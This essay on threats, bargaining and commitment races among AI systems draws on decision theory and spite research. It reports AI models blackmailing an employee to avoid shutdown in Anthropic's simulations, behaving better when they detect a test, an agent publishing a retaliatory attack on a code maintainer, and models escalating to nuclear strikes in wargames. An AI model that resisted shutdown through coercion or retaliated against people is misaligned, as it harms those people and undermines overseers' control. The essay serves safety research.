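Once a threatener has committed to carrying out its threat and made its demand, the target loses less by yielding than by refusing. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only the effects of its present act, so it yields. It may wish it had a reputation for refusing, but refusing now cannot undo the existing threat.

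An *updateless agent* follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains the idea with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads, paying only loses you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 on average, and a policy of not paying is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads.

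The same reasoning can support refusing a threat. Suppose the target considers its policy before it knows whether anyone will threaten it. If its policy is to yield, it expects a threat and a loss of 10. If its policy is to refuse, it loses nothing when the threatener foresees this and makes no threat, and 30 when the threatener doesn't foresee it. If the threatener foresees the policy with probability *r*, the expected loss from refusing is 30(1 − *r*), which is less than 10 when *r* is above two thirds. An updateless target that puts *r* at 80 per cent will refuse, even after a threat has arrived, while one that puts *r* at 50 per cent will yield. An updateless agent therefore refuses threats only if it believes that its policy influences enough threateners.

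AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a related view called *functional decision theory*. On this view, an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that others may also have run or predicted. If a threatener predicted the target's response before deciding whether to threaten, the target's procedure also helped determine that decision. A threatener who predicted a refusal would have left the target alone. Functional decision theory belongs to a wider family of views often called *logical decision theory*.

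Many philosophers are unconvinced by functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he thinks it is wrong in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report for a philosophy journal that rejected a paper on the theory. A target that refuses after a threat has arrived knowingly picks an option that is 20 worse, for the sake of a deterrent that has already failed. Defenders reply that agents with this policy do better on average, because most of them never receive the threat.

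DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a causal decision theorist can also commit in advance to refusing threats when others will see the commitment and respond to it. It would then refuse threats just as an updateless agent does, so the dispute between causal and updateless decision theory matters less for AI systems than it might seem to. The two kinds of agent differ when the agent had no chance to commit beforehand, or when nobody could have seen it do so.

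DiGiovanni also doubts that competition or training will push AI systems towards updateless decision-making. He thinks no neutral measure of success favours one decision theory, since each does best by its own standard. He cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about a common kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to estimate the value of its actions. Under some assumptions, such a system can only settle on the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for choices that somebody else has predicted. The result applies to one family of training methods and doesn't show what a more capable system would choose on reflection.

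### Yielding with a chosen probability

Never yielding is harmful when the other side has made an honest mistake. In his online novel *planecrash*, Yudkowsky proposed a softer policy, in which the target yields often enough to avoid most fights but not so often that the other side gains by making the demand. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies this policy to threats and commitments in general.

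Suppose two agents must divide 100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. One agent, the target, thinks that 50 each is fair, but the other demands 60. The target accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the demander's expected payoff is just under 60 × 5/6 = 50, slightly less than if it had asked for 50. If it demands 90, the target accepts with a probability just under 5/9. The target sets these probabilities so that the demander's expected payoff keeps falling slightly as its demand rises above 50.

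A target that rejected every demand above 50 would deter unfair demands equally well. But if it met an agent that demanded 60 anyway, it would get nothing, while under Samin's policy it gets 40 about five times in six, which is as often as it can accept without rewarding the demand. One of Samin's readers suggested a simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. That also makes 50 the best demand, but a target offered 40 would accept only 40 per cent of the time.

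Deals start to fail when the two agents disagree about what is fair. If each sincerely believes it deserves 60 out of 100, the target thinks the other agent deserves only 40. It therefore accepts a demand for 60 with a probability just under 40/60, or two thirds, and the deal fails more than a third of the time. The deal fails more than 57 per cent of the time if each believes it deserves 70, and about 89 per cent of the time if each believes it deserves 90.

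In the novel, children who play the game repeatedly learn to agree on what is fair, but agents with very different values might not. One of Samin's readers asked whether a target should change its idea of fairness after many failed deals, and worried that this would make it exploitable again, because others could gain by insisting on more. Samin replied that a mature agent dealing with aliens probably shouldn't change its idea of fairness, and certainly not towards an unequal split. This protects the agent from manipulation, but deals keep failing.

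A further problem arises when an agent can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose the target accepts a demand for 90 half the time, and the other agent can still get an equal split if the target refuses. That agent then expects 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70, which is more than the 50 it would get by offering an equal split at the start. To prevent this, the target must sometimes treat a refusal as final. But an agent may also have good reasons to return with a better offer, for example because it has learned that its alternatives are worse than it thought. No rule in the discussion under Samin's post allows for this without being exploitable.

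An older suggestion by Yudkowsky, which DiGiovanni discusses, avoids some of these losses without using chance. After a refusal, each agent offers a series of deals, each worse for itself than the last and slightly worse for the other side. For example, an agent that thinks it deserves 60 might first propose 60 for itself and 40 for the other, then 55 and 39, then 50 and 38, and so on. If the other agent does the same from its own side, they meet at 35 each. They waste 30 of the original 100, but neither gains by starting with a larger demand, because the other side's offers only get worse.

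DiGiovanni thinks an aggressive agent might refuse to take part in the procedure. He imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, which is confident that an aligned AI, Friendly, will back down from a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging conflict and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to check what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is much harder than verifying an ordinary promise.

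### The numbers for cheap threats

The same rule covers threats if we allow for the threatener's losses. The previous section's threshold was for a threatener that gets nothing if it makes no threat. Suppose instead that it would get *F*, its fair share. As before, it gets *G* if the target yields and loses *C* if it has to follow through. The threatener then expects to do worse by threatening as long as the target yields with a probability below (*F* + *C*)/(*G* + *C*).

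Samin's example is a game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin takes as the fair outcome.

| Case | Demander gets if the target yields | If the target refuses | Without the demand | Target can yield up to |
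|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 83% |
| Chicken | 5 | −100 | 2 | 97% |
| Running example | 10 | −1 | 0 | 9% |

In Chicken, the target can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still make it unprofitable for the other driver to commit to going straight. It crashes only 3 per cent of the time and loses about 4 on average instead of 100. Samin has this kind of case in mind when he says that an agent can give in to most threats without encouraging them.

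In the running example, the threatener loses only 1 by following through, so the target must refuse at least ten times in eleven. If the target refuses at this minimum rate and somebody threatens it anyway, it loses about 28.2 on average, compared with 30 if it never yields. The table below compares the three policies when some of the 100 possible threateners have bound themselves without foreseeing the target's policy.

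| Policy | Loss if all foresee it | Loss if 10 don't | Loss if 50 don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield whenever it is cheaper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never yield | 0 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Yield just under one time in eleven | 0 | 282 | 1,409 |

The probabilistic policy is therefore hardly better than flat refusal against a threatener that can do great harm while losing little itself, the kind that worries s-risk researchers most. It works far better in Chicken because the threatener also stands to lose a great deal.

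Both forms of refusal have one important advantage over a policy of yielding whenever the target would lose less by doing so. The 9 per cent limit depends only on what the threatener gains and loses, so raising the threatened harm from 30 to 300 doesn't make the target any more likely to yield. A threatener that knows the target's policy therefore has no reason to look for something worse to threaten. If the threatener doesn't know the policy, however, the target may end up losing 300.

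### Practical difficulties with the policy

**Estimating the threatener's payoffs.** The target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the threatener might lose anything between 0.1 and 1 by following through, the target has to plan for a loss of 0.1 and yield less than 1 per cent of the time. Samin advises a target not to yield at all if it knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

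**Choosing at random.** Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that it is hard to justify deciding by chance without accepting some awkward consequences. Here, a target that rolls a die and gets "refuse" will lose 20 more by refusing than by paying, so it needs some way to make itself follow the roll. Others also have to know the odds in advance, because a threatener that sees a target pay once can't tell whether that target pays one time in eleven or always.

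**Optimistic opponents.** A commenter in *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that accepting offers at random can't get a rational opponent to offer more than a fixed minimum would, and that it encourages over-optimistic opponents to risk a low offer. The first objection is correct, but Samin's policy is meant to help when an opponent makes an unfair demand anyway. The second is more serious for an AI that deals with many optimists, because a few early successes could convince them that its stated odds are false.

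**Recognizing a threat.** Samin says that a target should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't depend on the target. A reader pointed out that anyone would swerve if a boulder rolled towards their car. If targets give way to forces of nature, threateners have an incentive to look like them, for instance by sending a representative with no power to negotiate. Samin replies that the target should swerve for a natural boulder but refuse to give way to one that somebody set rolling, or turned themselves into, to influence the target. Likewise, a tenant should pay rent because eviction isn't merely a threat. It benefits the landlord, who would rather let the flat to someone who pays.

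This fits the definition of a threat as harm that is useful only as pressure, but the target now has to know the boulder's history. It could mistakenly give in to a disguised threatener, or mistakenly refuse to make way for something that was never going to respond to its policy. The theory behind these answers also has no exact version yet. When a reader asked Samin for one, another reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky call it an open problem.

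### Would anyone threaten such an agent?

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans to research ways of bargaining that limit the damage when AI systems make incompatible demands. A reader replied that smart agents using logical decision theory should solve the problem without such methods, and pointed to Samin's post. The reader argued that no rational agent will threaten a target that can't be profitably threatened, and that it doesn't matter who commits first, because the target responds to a demand in the same way no matter when the other side made it.

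DiGiovanni answered that this overlooks what the threatener knew when it committed. It would be irrational to commit to threatening a target that it knows will refuse, but the threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected the target to follow some other policy. If it thought that one target in five would yield, committing was a sensible gamble. When it then meets a target that refuses ten times in eleven, it will usually have to carry out its threat, which leaves both sides worse off than if it had known the target's policy.

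DiGiovanni's 2023 post gives reasons to doubt that Bob should have foreseen the target's policy. He argues that the policy prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the others choose their own policies as a best response to it. He finds neither assumption plausible. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, rely on different evidence or start from different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. They may also have to make their most important commitments before they are especially good at bargaining.

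The target declines to adapt its policy to the threatener's because adapting would make it exploitable. The threatener can reason the same way. It may bind itself to a demand because it expects most targets to give in when nothing can change the demand. If both sides are updateless, each chooses without taking the other's choice into account, as in a game of Chicken in which both drivers decide at the same moment. Both can have reasonable expectations about the other and still end up with an executed threat.

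Defenders often add that superintelligent systems would surely work out how to avoid this, but Soto doubts it in a reply to Yudkowsky. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a system becomes more capable, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. Bargaining may be more like playing the copy, because more capable systems will find better ways both to cooperate and to get a larger share. Soto admits that cooperation might still improve faster, but he thinks this assumption needs its own argument.

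Samin's argument shows that it isn't worth threatening a target whose policy you know, but DiGiovanni is right that an agent can act rationally on what it knows without knowing the target's policy. His reply shows only that conflict between rational agents is possible, and he doesn't claim that it is likely. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall and aggressive demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

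The underlying disagreement is about what share of threateners would commit without foreseeing the target's policy. In the running example, the probabilistic policy beats yielding as long as that share is below about 35 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of it for advanced AI systems. Another commenter under Samin's post, who agrees with DiGiovanni, notes that some differences between targets and threateners could favour targets, such as the chance for targets to cooperate with one another, while other differences could favour threateners.

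Samin's case is much stronger for ordinary bargaining than for extortion. An agent that wrongly commits itself to demanding 60 out of 100 still gets a deal about five times in six, so a mistaken forecast does limited damage. But if it wrongly commits itself to a terrible threat that is easy to carry out, it will usually have to follow through.

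## What makes an AI system inclined to threaten

The threatener in the running example loses 1 whenever it carries out a threat, so it makes threats only if enough targets are likely to yield. Another AI system might mind fighting less because, for example, it values a rival's losses or cares more about punishing a refusal than about reaching a deal. Clifton calls these *conflict-prone preferences*. An AI system will usually try to preserve its preferences, so they could last much longer than a mistaken belief about a rival.

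### Spite, unforgivingness and risk-seeking

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent *spiteful* if it wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. The spite may be directed at everyone or only at a particular group. It may also be vengefulness, a wish to harm those who seem to have wronged the agent. An agent that punishes others only to deter them isn't spiteful in this sense.

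Suppose the threatener in the running example is slightly spiteful and counts each unit the target loses as a gain of 0.02 units for itself. If it carries out the threat, it still loses 1 unit, but the target's loss of 30 is worth 0.6 to it. By its own values, its net loss therefore falls from 1 to 0.4. The table shows what happens as the spite grows.

| Value placed on each unit the target loses | Felt value of a concession | Felt value of carrying out the threat | Share of targets that must yield for threats to pay |
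|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 | 9.1% |
| 0.02 | 10.2 | −0.4 | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 11 | +2 | None |
| 0.6 | 16 | +17 | None |

At any value above one thirtieth, the threatener would rather carry out the threat than back down, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance, and a target that can inspect its preferences will believe the threat. In the last row, the threatener would rather the target refuse than concede.

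An AI system that liked harming everyone enough would attack whether or not it had a demand to make, so strictly speaking it would not be threatening anyone. A vengeful system wants to harm only those who refuse its demands. It reliably punishes them and leaves compliant targets alone, which gives targets a reason to comply.

Spite also leaves fewer deals that could stop a fight after the target refuses. The target would still pay any amount below 30. A threatener without spite would accept any payment, but one with a spite value of 0.1 would demand at least 1.8, and one with a value of 0.6 at least 10.6. As spite grows without limit, the minimum approaches 30 and no deal remains. Clifton considers that extreme, which he calls pure spite, quite unlikely, but milder spite still makes it easier for bargaining to fail.

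*Unforgivingness* means that an agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. If two unforgiving agents prefer different settlements, they will behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit. This preference is especially worrying if the punishment consists of causing suffering, because the agent has no reason to stop.

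A *risk-seeking* agent will gamble on a large gain even when a smaller, safer one is better on average. In the earlier example with ordinary and hardy targets, all targets yielded to a demand for 7, but hardy ones refused a demand for 10. Suppose that three in five targets are ordinary and that the threatener loses 1 when it carries out a threat. Demanding 10 then brings in 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 on average, so a threatener that maximizes its average gain demands 7 and harms nobody. A risk-seeking threatener might value a gain by its square, so that 10 counts as 100 and 7 as 49. If it still counts the loss as 1, demanding 10 is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1 = 59.6 to it, which is more than 49. It therefore demands 10 and carries out its threat against the two in five targets that refuse.

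### How training could produce these preferences

Training that rewards a system for beating others may make it more inclined to threaten. Suppose two systems would each score 50 on a task, but one can give up 2 points to reduce the other's score by 5. A system maximising its own score would leave its rival alone. But if the developer keeps only the winner, the system does better to attack and win by 48 to 45. After many such rounds, the surviving systems may have learned to value their rivals' losses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that competitive training could favour vengefulness, aggression and risk-seeking in this way, as evolution plausibly did in humans. The pressure is probably strongest with few competitors, because hurting one rival among a thousand rarely changes who comes first.

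Spite can also benefit an agent because of how others respond to it. In games like Chicken, a driver known to be spiteful gets their way more often, because the other driver expects them to accept a crash. This works only if the other driver knows about the spite. Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Dekel and colleagues that selection doesn't favour such preferences when nobody can observe them. Training AI systems that can read one another's goals could therefore encourage spite, though the same transparency might help them reach deals.

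Training can also leave excessive punishments uncorrected. Suppose several systems learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If none of them ever betrays another, the punishment never happens, and nothing in training shows that it is too severe. A system might also acquire a simple desire to punish because this is easier to learn than how to work out when punishment is useful.

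AI systems also learn from people, who often take revenge that does them no good. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which reports that people playing economic games retaliate even when they know they won't meet the other player again. When choosing a punishment, people also pay more attention to matching the offence than to preventing future harm. A system that learns by imitating people could pick up the same tendency. A wish to harm everyone is rare in humans, so imitation seems more likely to produce vengefulness or hostility towards outsiders.

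An AI could also misread human behaviour. Someone who lashes out in a dispute may regret it later, and an AI that takes the outburst to show what the person really wants will be more aggressive than that person would approve of. Clifton notes that inferring preferences is especially hard in disputes, because people's actions also depend on what they believe about the other side. Macé and colleagues point out that some belief systems condemn sinners to eternal torment, far more than deterrence seems to require. An AI that learned that wrongdoers deserve to suffer could act on that belief with far more power than any person has had.

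### Malicious personas

Language models can become hostile without any training in conflict. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a chatbot that researchers trained on sloppy computer code. When they asked it for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI systems should enslave humans. It also said it wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, called the finding totally accidental.

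A possible explanation is that the training changed the model's *persona*, the character it plays when it answers. A character that writes bad code for people may also dislike them. In humans, spite tends to occur with other dark traits such as sadism, and a model that learned about people from their writing could reproduce these traits together.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* lists five publications on personas from the first half of the year. They focus on how models generalize some personality traits from their training and not others. Two are about *inoculation prompting*, in which developers ask for a bad trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. One identifies a confound in earlier results, and the other reports a method that works better. The group has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

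This work makes it more plausible that an AI could become malicious by accident. It is weaker evidence for lasting spite, because a chatbot that says it wants to kill people may lose that persona in a different conversation or after a little more training.

Macé and colleagues suggest precautions against spite that might not burden developers much. Developers could judge systems by their own scores rather than by whether they beat others, replace some zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove examples of pointless retaliation from the training data. Recognizing spite is the hard part, because a useful AI may sometimes have to punish others for breaking agreements. If rivals know that an AI is less spiteful, they might also offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful the AI is or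 may already have committed themselves. They think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm, but they aren't confident that anyone can reduce it in an AI whose goals have otherwise gone wrong.

### Blackmail without malice

Almost any goal can give an AI a reason to make threats, even if it has none of these preferences. The best-known example comes from simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models from many developers sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down.

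In one version, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's email. It learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent with the approval of the company's leaders. The agent can accept the shutdown, object to it, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels it. Exposing the affair would be useful to the agent only as pressure, so the threat would be a clear case of extortion.

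*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model reasoned that it couldn't serve American interests after a shutdown and that Kyle's affair was its most effective leverage. It recognized that using the affair might be blackmail, but decided that the stakes were high enough. Nothing in the passage suggests that it wanted Kyle to suffer.

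Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of trials. It also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never choosing blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the behaviour mostly from text it was trained on before its safety training, probably including science fiction about misbehaving AI. The safety training at the time was almost entirely conversations, with very little about acting as an agent. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

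They then tried several ways of training the behaviour out. The first three rows below give the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row gives the rate for blackmail alone, from a separate experiment.

| Training material | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 22% | 15% |
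| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI | 65% | 19% |

The third method used only 3 million tokens (fragments of words), and none of its examples put the AI itself in a dilemma. Its results are therefore better evidence of a broad change in behaviour than results from training on situations that resemble the test.

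Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that had this kind of training, so the perfect scores of later models are more informative.

A model may also behave well because it detects signs of a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for being under evaluation. Its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent, still far below the 96 per cent for Opus 4. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on detecting the test, although suppressing these signals could have affected its reasoning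 in other ways.

The staged scenario could also make models seem more prone to blackmail than they are. It presents the model with a secret, a victim and a deadline, a combination that would be rare in a real office. A model that treats the scenario as fiction may also do what the story seems to require.

Even a perfectly realistic blackmail test would leave much unknown about how a model bargains. The blackmail rate measures how often a model makes a threat, but not whether it would carry out the threat after a refusal, which is when the harm occurs. What a model learns may also not carry over to other situations. A model might accept shutdown because it has learned to respect its overseers' decisions, but that gives it no clear reason to avoid threats when the same overseers tell it to get the best possible deal from a rival's AI.

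### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permission to act on its own. It submitted a minor performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the changes.

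The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and the agent later apologized. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, along with the file that defined the agent's personality. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contained instructions not to stand down when right and not to be an asshole, but no instructions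 to threaten anyone or seek revenge.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence for autonomy is 59 hours of continuous activity that included the code request, the attack and the apology. He also thinks the agent researched and wrote its long posts too quickly for a person. But the owner is anonymous, and no outsider has seen full logs of what the agent did.

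The post wasn't strictly a threat, because the agent did the harm without first announcing it as a penalty for refusing. It is closer to retaliation, or to pressure that begins before any demand. It is relevant because so little provoked it. In the blackmail tests the agent faces its own destruction, whereas this one had only had a small code change rejected. If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, an ordinary instruction to be stubborn was enough to make the agent respond to a rejection with a personal attack. The apology and the absence of further attacks are evidence against a lasting grudge.

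### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Simulated crises are closer to bargaining between AI systems, because both sides can threaten and respond over many turns. In early studies from 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

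In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

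| Model | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% of games | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% of games | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% of games | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game, and both did in 95 per cent of games. Some models also treated their reputation as a way to pressure opponents. Gemini, for instance, wrote that its unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait".

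**Threats carried out.** The closest measure of whether the models carried out their threats is how often their actions matched their announcements. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in roughly three turns out of four, and Gemini in half. When Claude took actions in the middle of the scale or above, it went further than it had announced in at least 60 per cent of cases and almost never did less. Claude may still have bluffed about severe actions, because Payne groups turns by the action taken, so a severe threat followed by a mild action would count as a mild turn. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents made its already extreme choices worse.

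The models seldom yielded to threats. The opponent reduced its aggression after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of actual nuclear uses. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of choices.

Payne suggests that training may have made surrender unusually hard for the models, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The second explanation fits some of their reasoning. In one game, Claude's reasoning described a dangerous spiral on both sides, but it escalated anyway because backing down would show its rivals that pressure works. Human leaders also worry about their reputations, yet many of the threats in Sechser's data succeeded.

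A model's restraint in one situation poorly predicted what it would do in another. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and lost all of them against the other models, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, just after its opponent had predicted a conventional attack. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of those differences.

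He also concludes that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict, but the evidence for this is weak. When two copies of Claude played each other and each regarded the other as highly credible, one used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended at turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 regarded each other as equally credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns.

The design probably encouraged aggression. Every game ended with a winner, and some scenarios warned that backing down would lose a side its allies. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so it's hard to know how much of Gemini's erratic play came from the model rather than its role. Nuclear strikes helped a side win, so they were useful for more than pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 is from the generation that Anthropic trained before it changed its safety training, and newer models might not play the same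 way. Still, the games give us reason to doubt that one side will give in and keep conflicts between AI systems peaceful.

### What rules should say about threats

Anthropic describes how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the constitution doesn't directly mention situations like the blackmail test, so Claude has to apply broader principles to them. In one of their examples, a model given the new training considers blackmailing Kyle and rejects it. It reasons that blackmail would violate his privacy and manipulate him through threats, and that an AI willing to do this to avoid shutdown ought to be shut down.

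These principles work well when the AI is an office assistant and the target is one of its overseers, but they are harder to apply when an AI negotiates for a company or a government. Its client may want it to warn a supplier about a lawsuit or threaten sanctions against a state that breaks a treaty, and a complete ban on threats would leave the client exposed to rivals with no such rule. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. That would require a more detailed rule covering which harms an AI may never threaten, whoever its client is, and what it should do when a permitted threat fails. For s-risks, the most important part would be a ban on threatening to create suffering and on carrying out any such threat the AI has already made.

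## The incentive to commit first

An AI system with no desire for conflict may still gain by binding itself to an aggressive demand, if its rivals learn of the demand before they make commitments of their own. Its rivals have the same reason to commit early. In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. The agents risk making *incompatible commitments*, which are binding demands that cannot all succeed.

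Kokotajlo sets out the argument in *The Commitment Races problem*, and notes that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2009.

### Why each agent wants to commit early

The argument is about consequentialists, a word Kokotajlo uses narrowly for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. If somebody deliberately puts such an agent in a bad position, it responds as it would if bad luck had put it there.

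He calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and probably won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, and so tend to yield to credible threats.

Concern for reputation can keep consequentialist agents from yielding to threats. For example, a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over lunch money if paying would invite much more bullying. But reputation may not matter enough when a single encounter has very high stakes, or when few others will hear about the outcome.

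Repeated dealings don't necessarily help either. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any division that gives each more than it could secure alone, because each expects to be punished for departing from it. If one player binds itself to punish every departure from a 90–10 split, and the other learns this before choosing, the two may settle on 90–10 permanently.

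An agent that commits first can get a better deal, as long as the other agent learns of the commitment in time to adapt. The other agent wants the same advantage, so it would rather commit before it learns of any such commitment. Both then have a reason to stop thinking and commit sooner than they otherwise would.

Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to stop one turn before the other. Suppose two AIs would ideally think about bargaining for ten months before committing. If one plans to commit after nine months, the other does better by committing after eight, and so on.

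The race to commit first stops when an agent gains more from another month of thinking than from being first. But each agent counts only its own losses, not the harm a hasty commitment could do to its rival and to any minds that would suffer if a threat were carried out.

### Dividing 100

Suppose two AIs must divide 100, and each binds itself to demand either 60 or 40 without seeing what the other has chosen. If both demand 60, they get nothing. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally, so each gets 50.

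| | B commits to 60 | B commits to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 60** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| **A commits to 40** | A gets 40, B gets 60 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B committing to 60. If A commits to 60, it expects 60(1 − *p*). If it commits to 40, it expects 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 10*p*. Committing to 60 is better when *p* is below 0.2.

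If both AIs put *p* at 0.1, each expects 54 from committing to 60 and 49 from committing to 40. Because each thinks conflict is unlikely, both commit to 60 and get nothing. If either had put *p* above 0.2, it would have committed to 40 and they would have had a deal.

A punishment for refusing makes the AIs more cautious. Suppose both AIs also bind themselves to punish a rival that refuses their demand, so that a clash leaves each at −100 instead of 0. Committing to 60 is then worthwhile only when *p* is below 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent. But two AIs that each put *p* at 5 per cent will still commit to 60, and each will end up 150 below an even split, compared with 50 below without the punishment.

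Whether harsher punishments reduce the total harm depends on how many AIs ignore them. Suppose one AI in twenty commits to 60 however severe the punishment is, perhaps because it committed before learning the severity. The others know what share of AIs commit to 60, and do the same as long as they gain by doing so. The table shows an AI's average loss from clashes, compared with an even split.

| Value of a clash to each AI | *p* below which committing to 60 pays | Share that commits to 60 | Chance of a clash | Average loss |
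|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2 |
| −100 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.44% | 0.7 |
| −1,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.25% | 2.6 |
| −10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |

At a punishment of −100, many AIs are deterred and the average loss falls. By −1,000, the punishment has deterred every AI it can. Beyond that, increasing it makes clashes between the remaining AIs worse but no rarer. The bottom of the table matters most for s-risks, because a few AIs that committed in ignorance could account for nearly all the harm.

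### Being first doesn't depend on the clock

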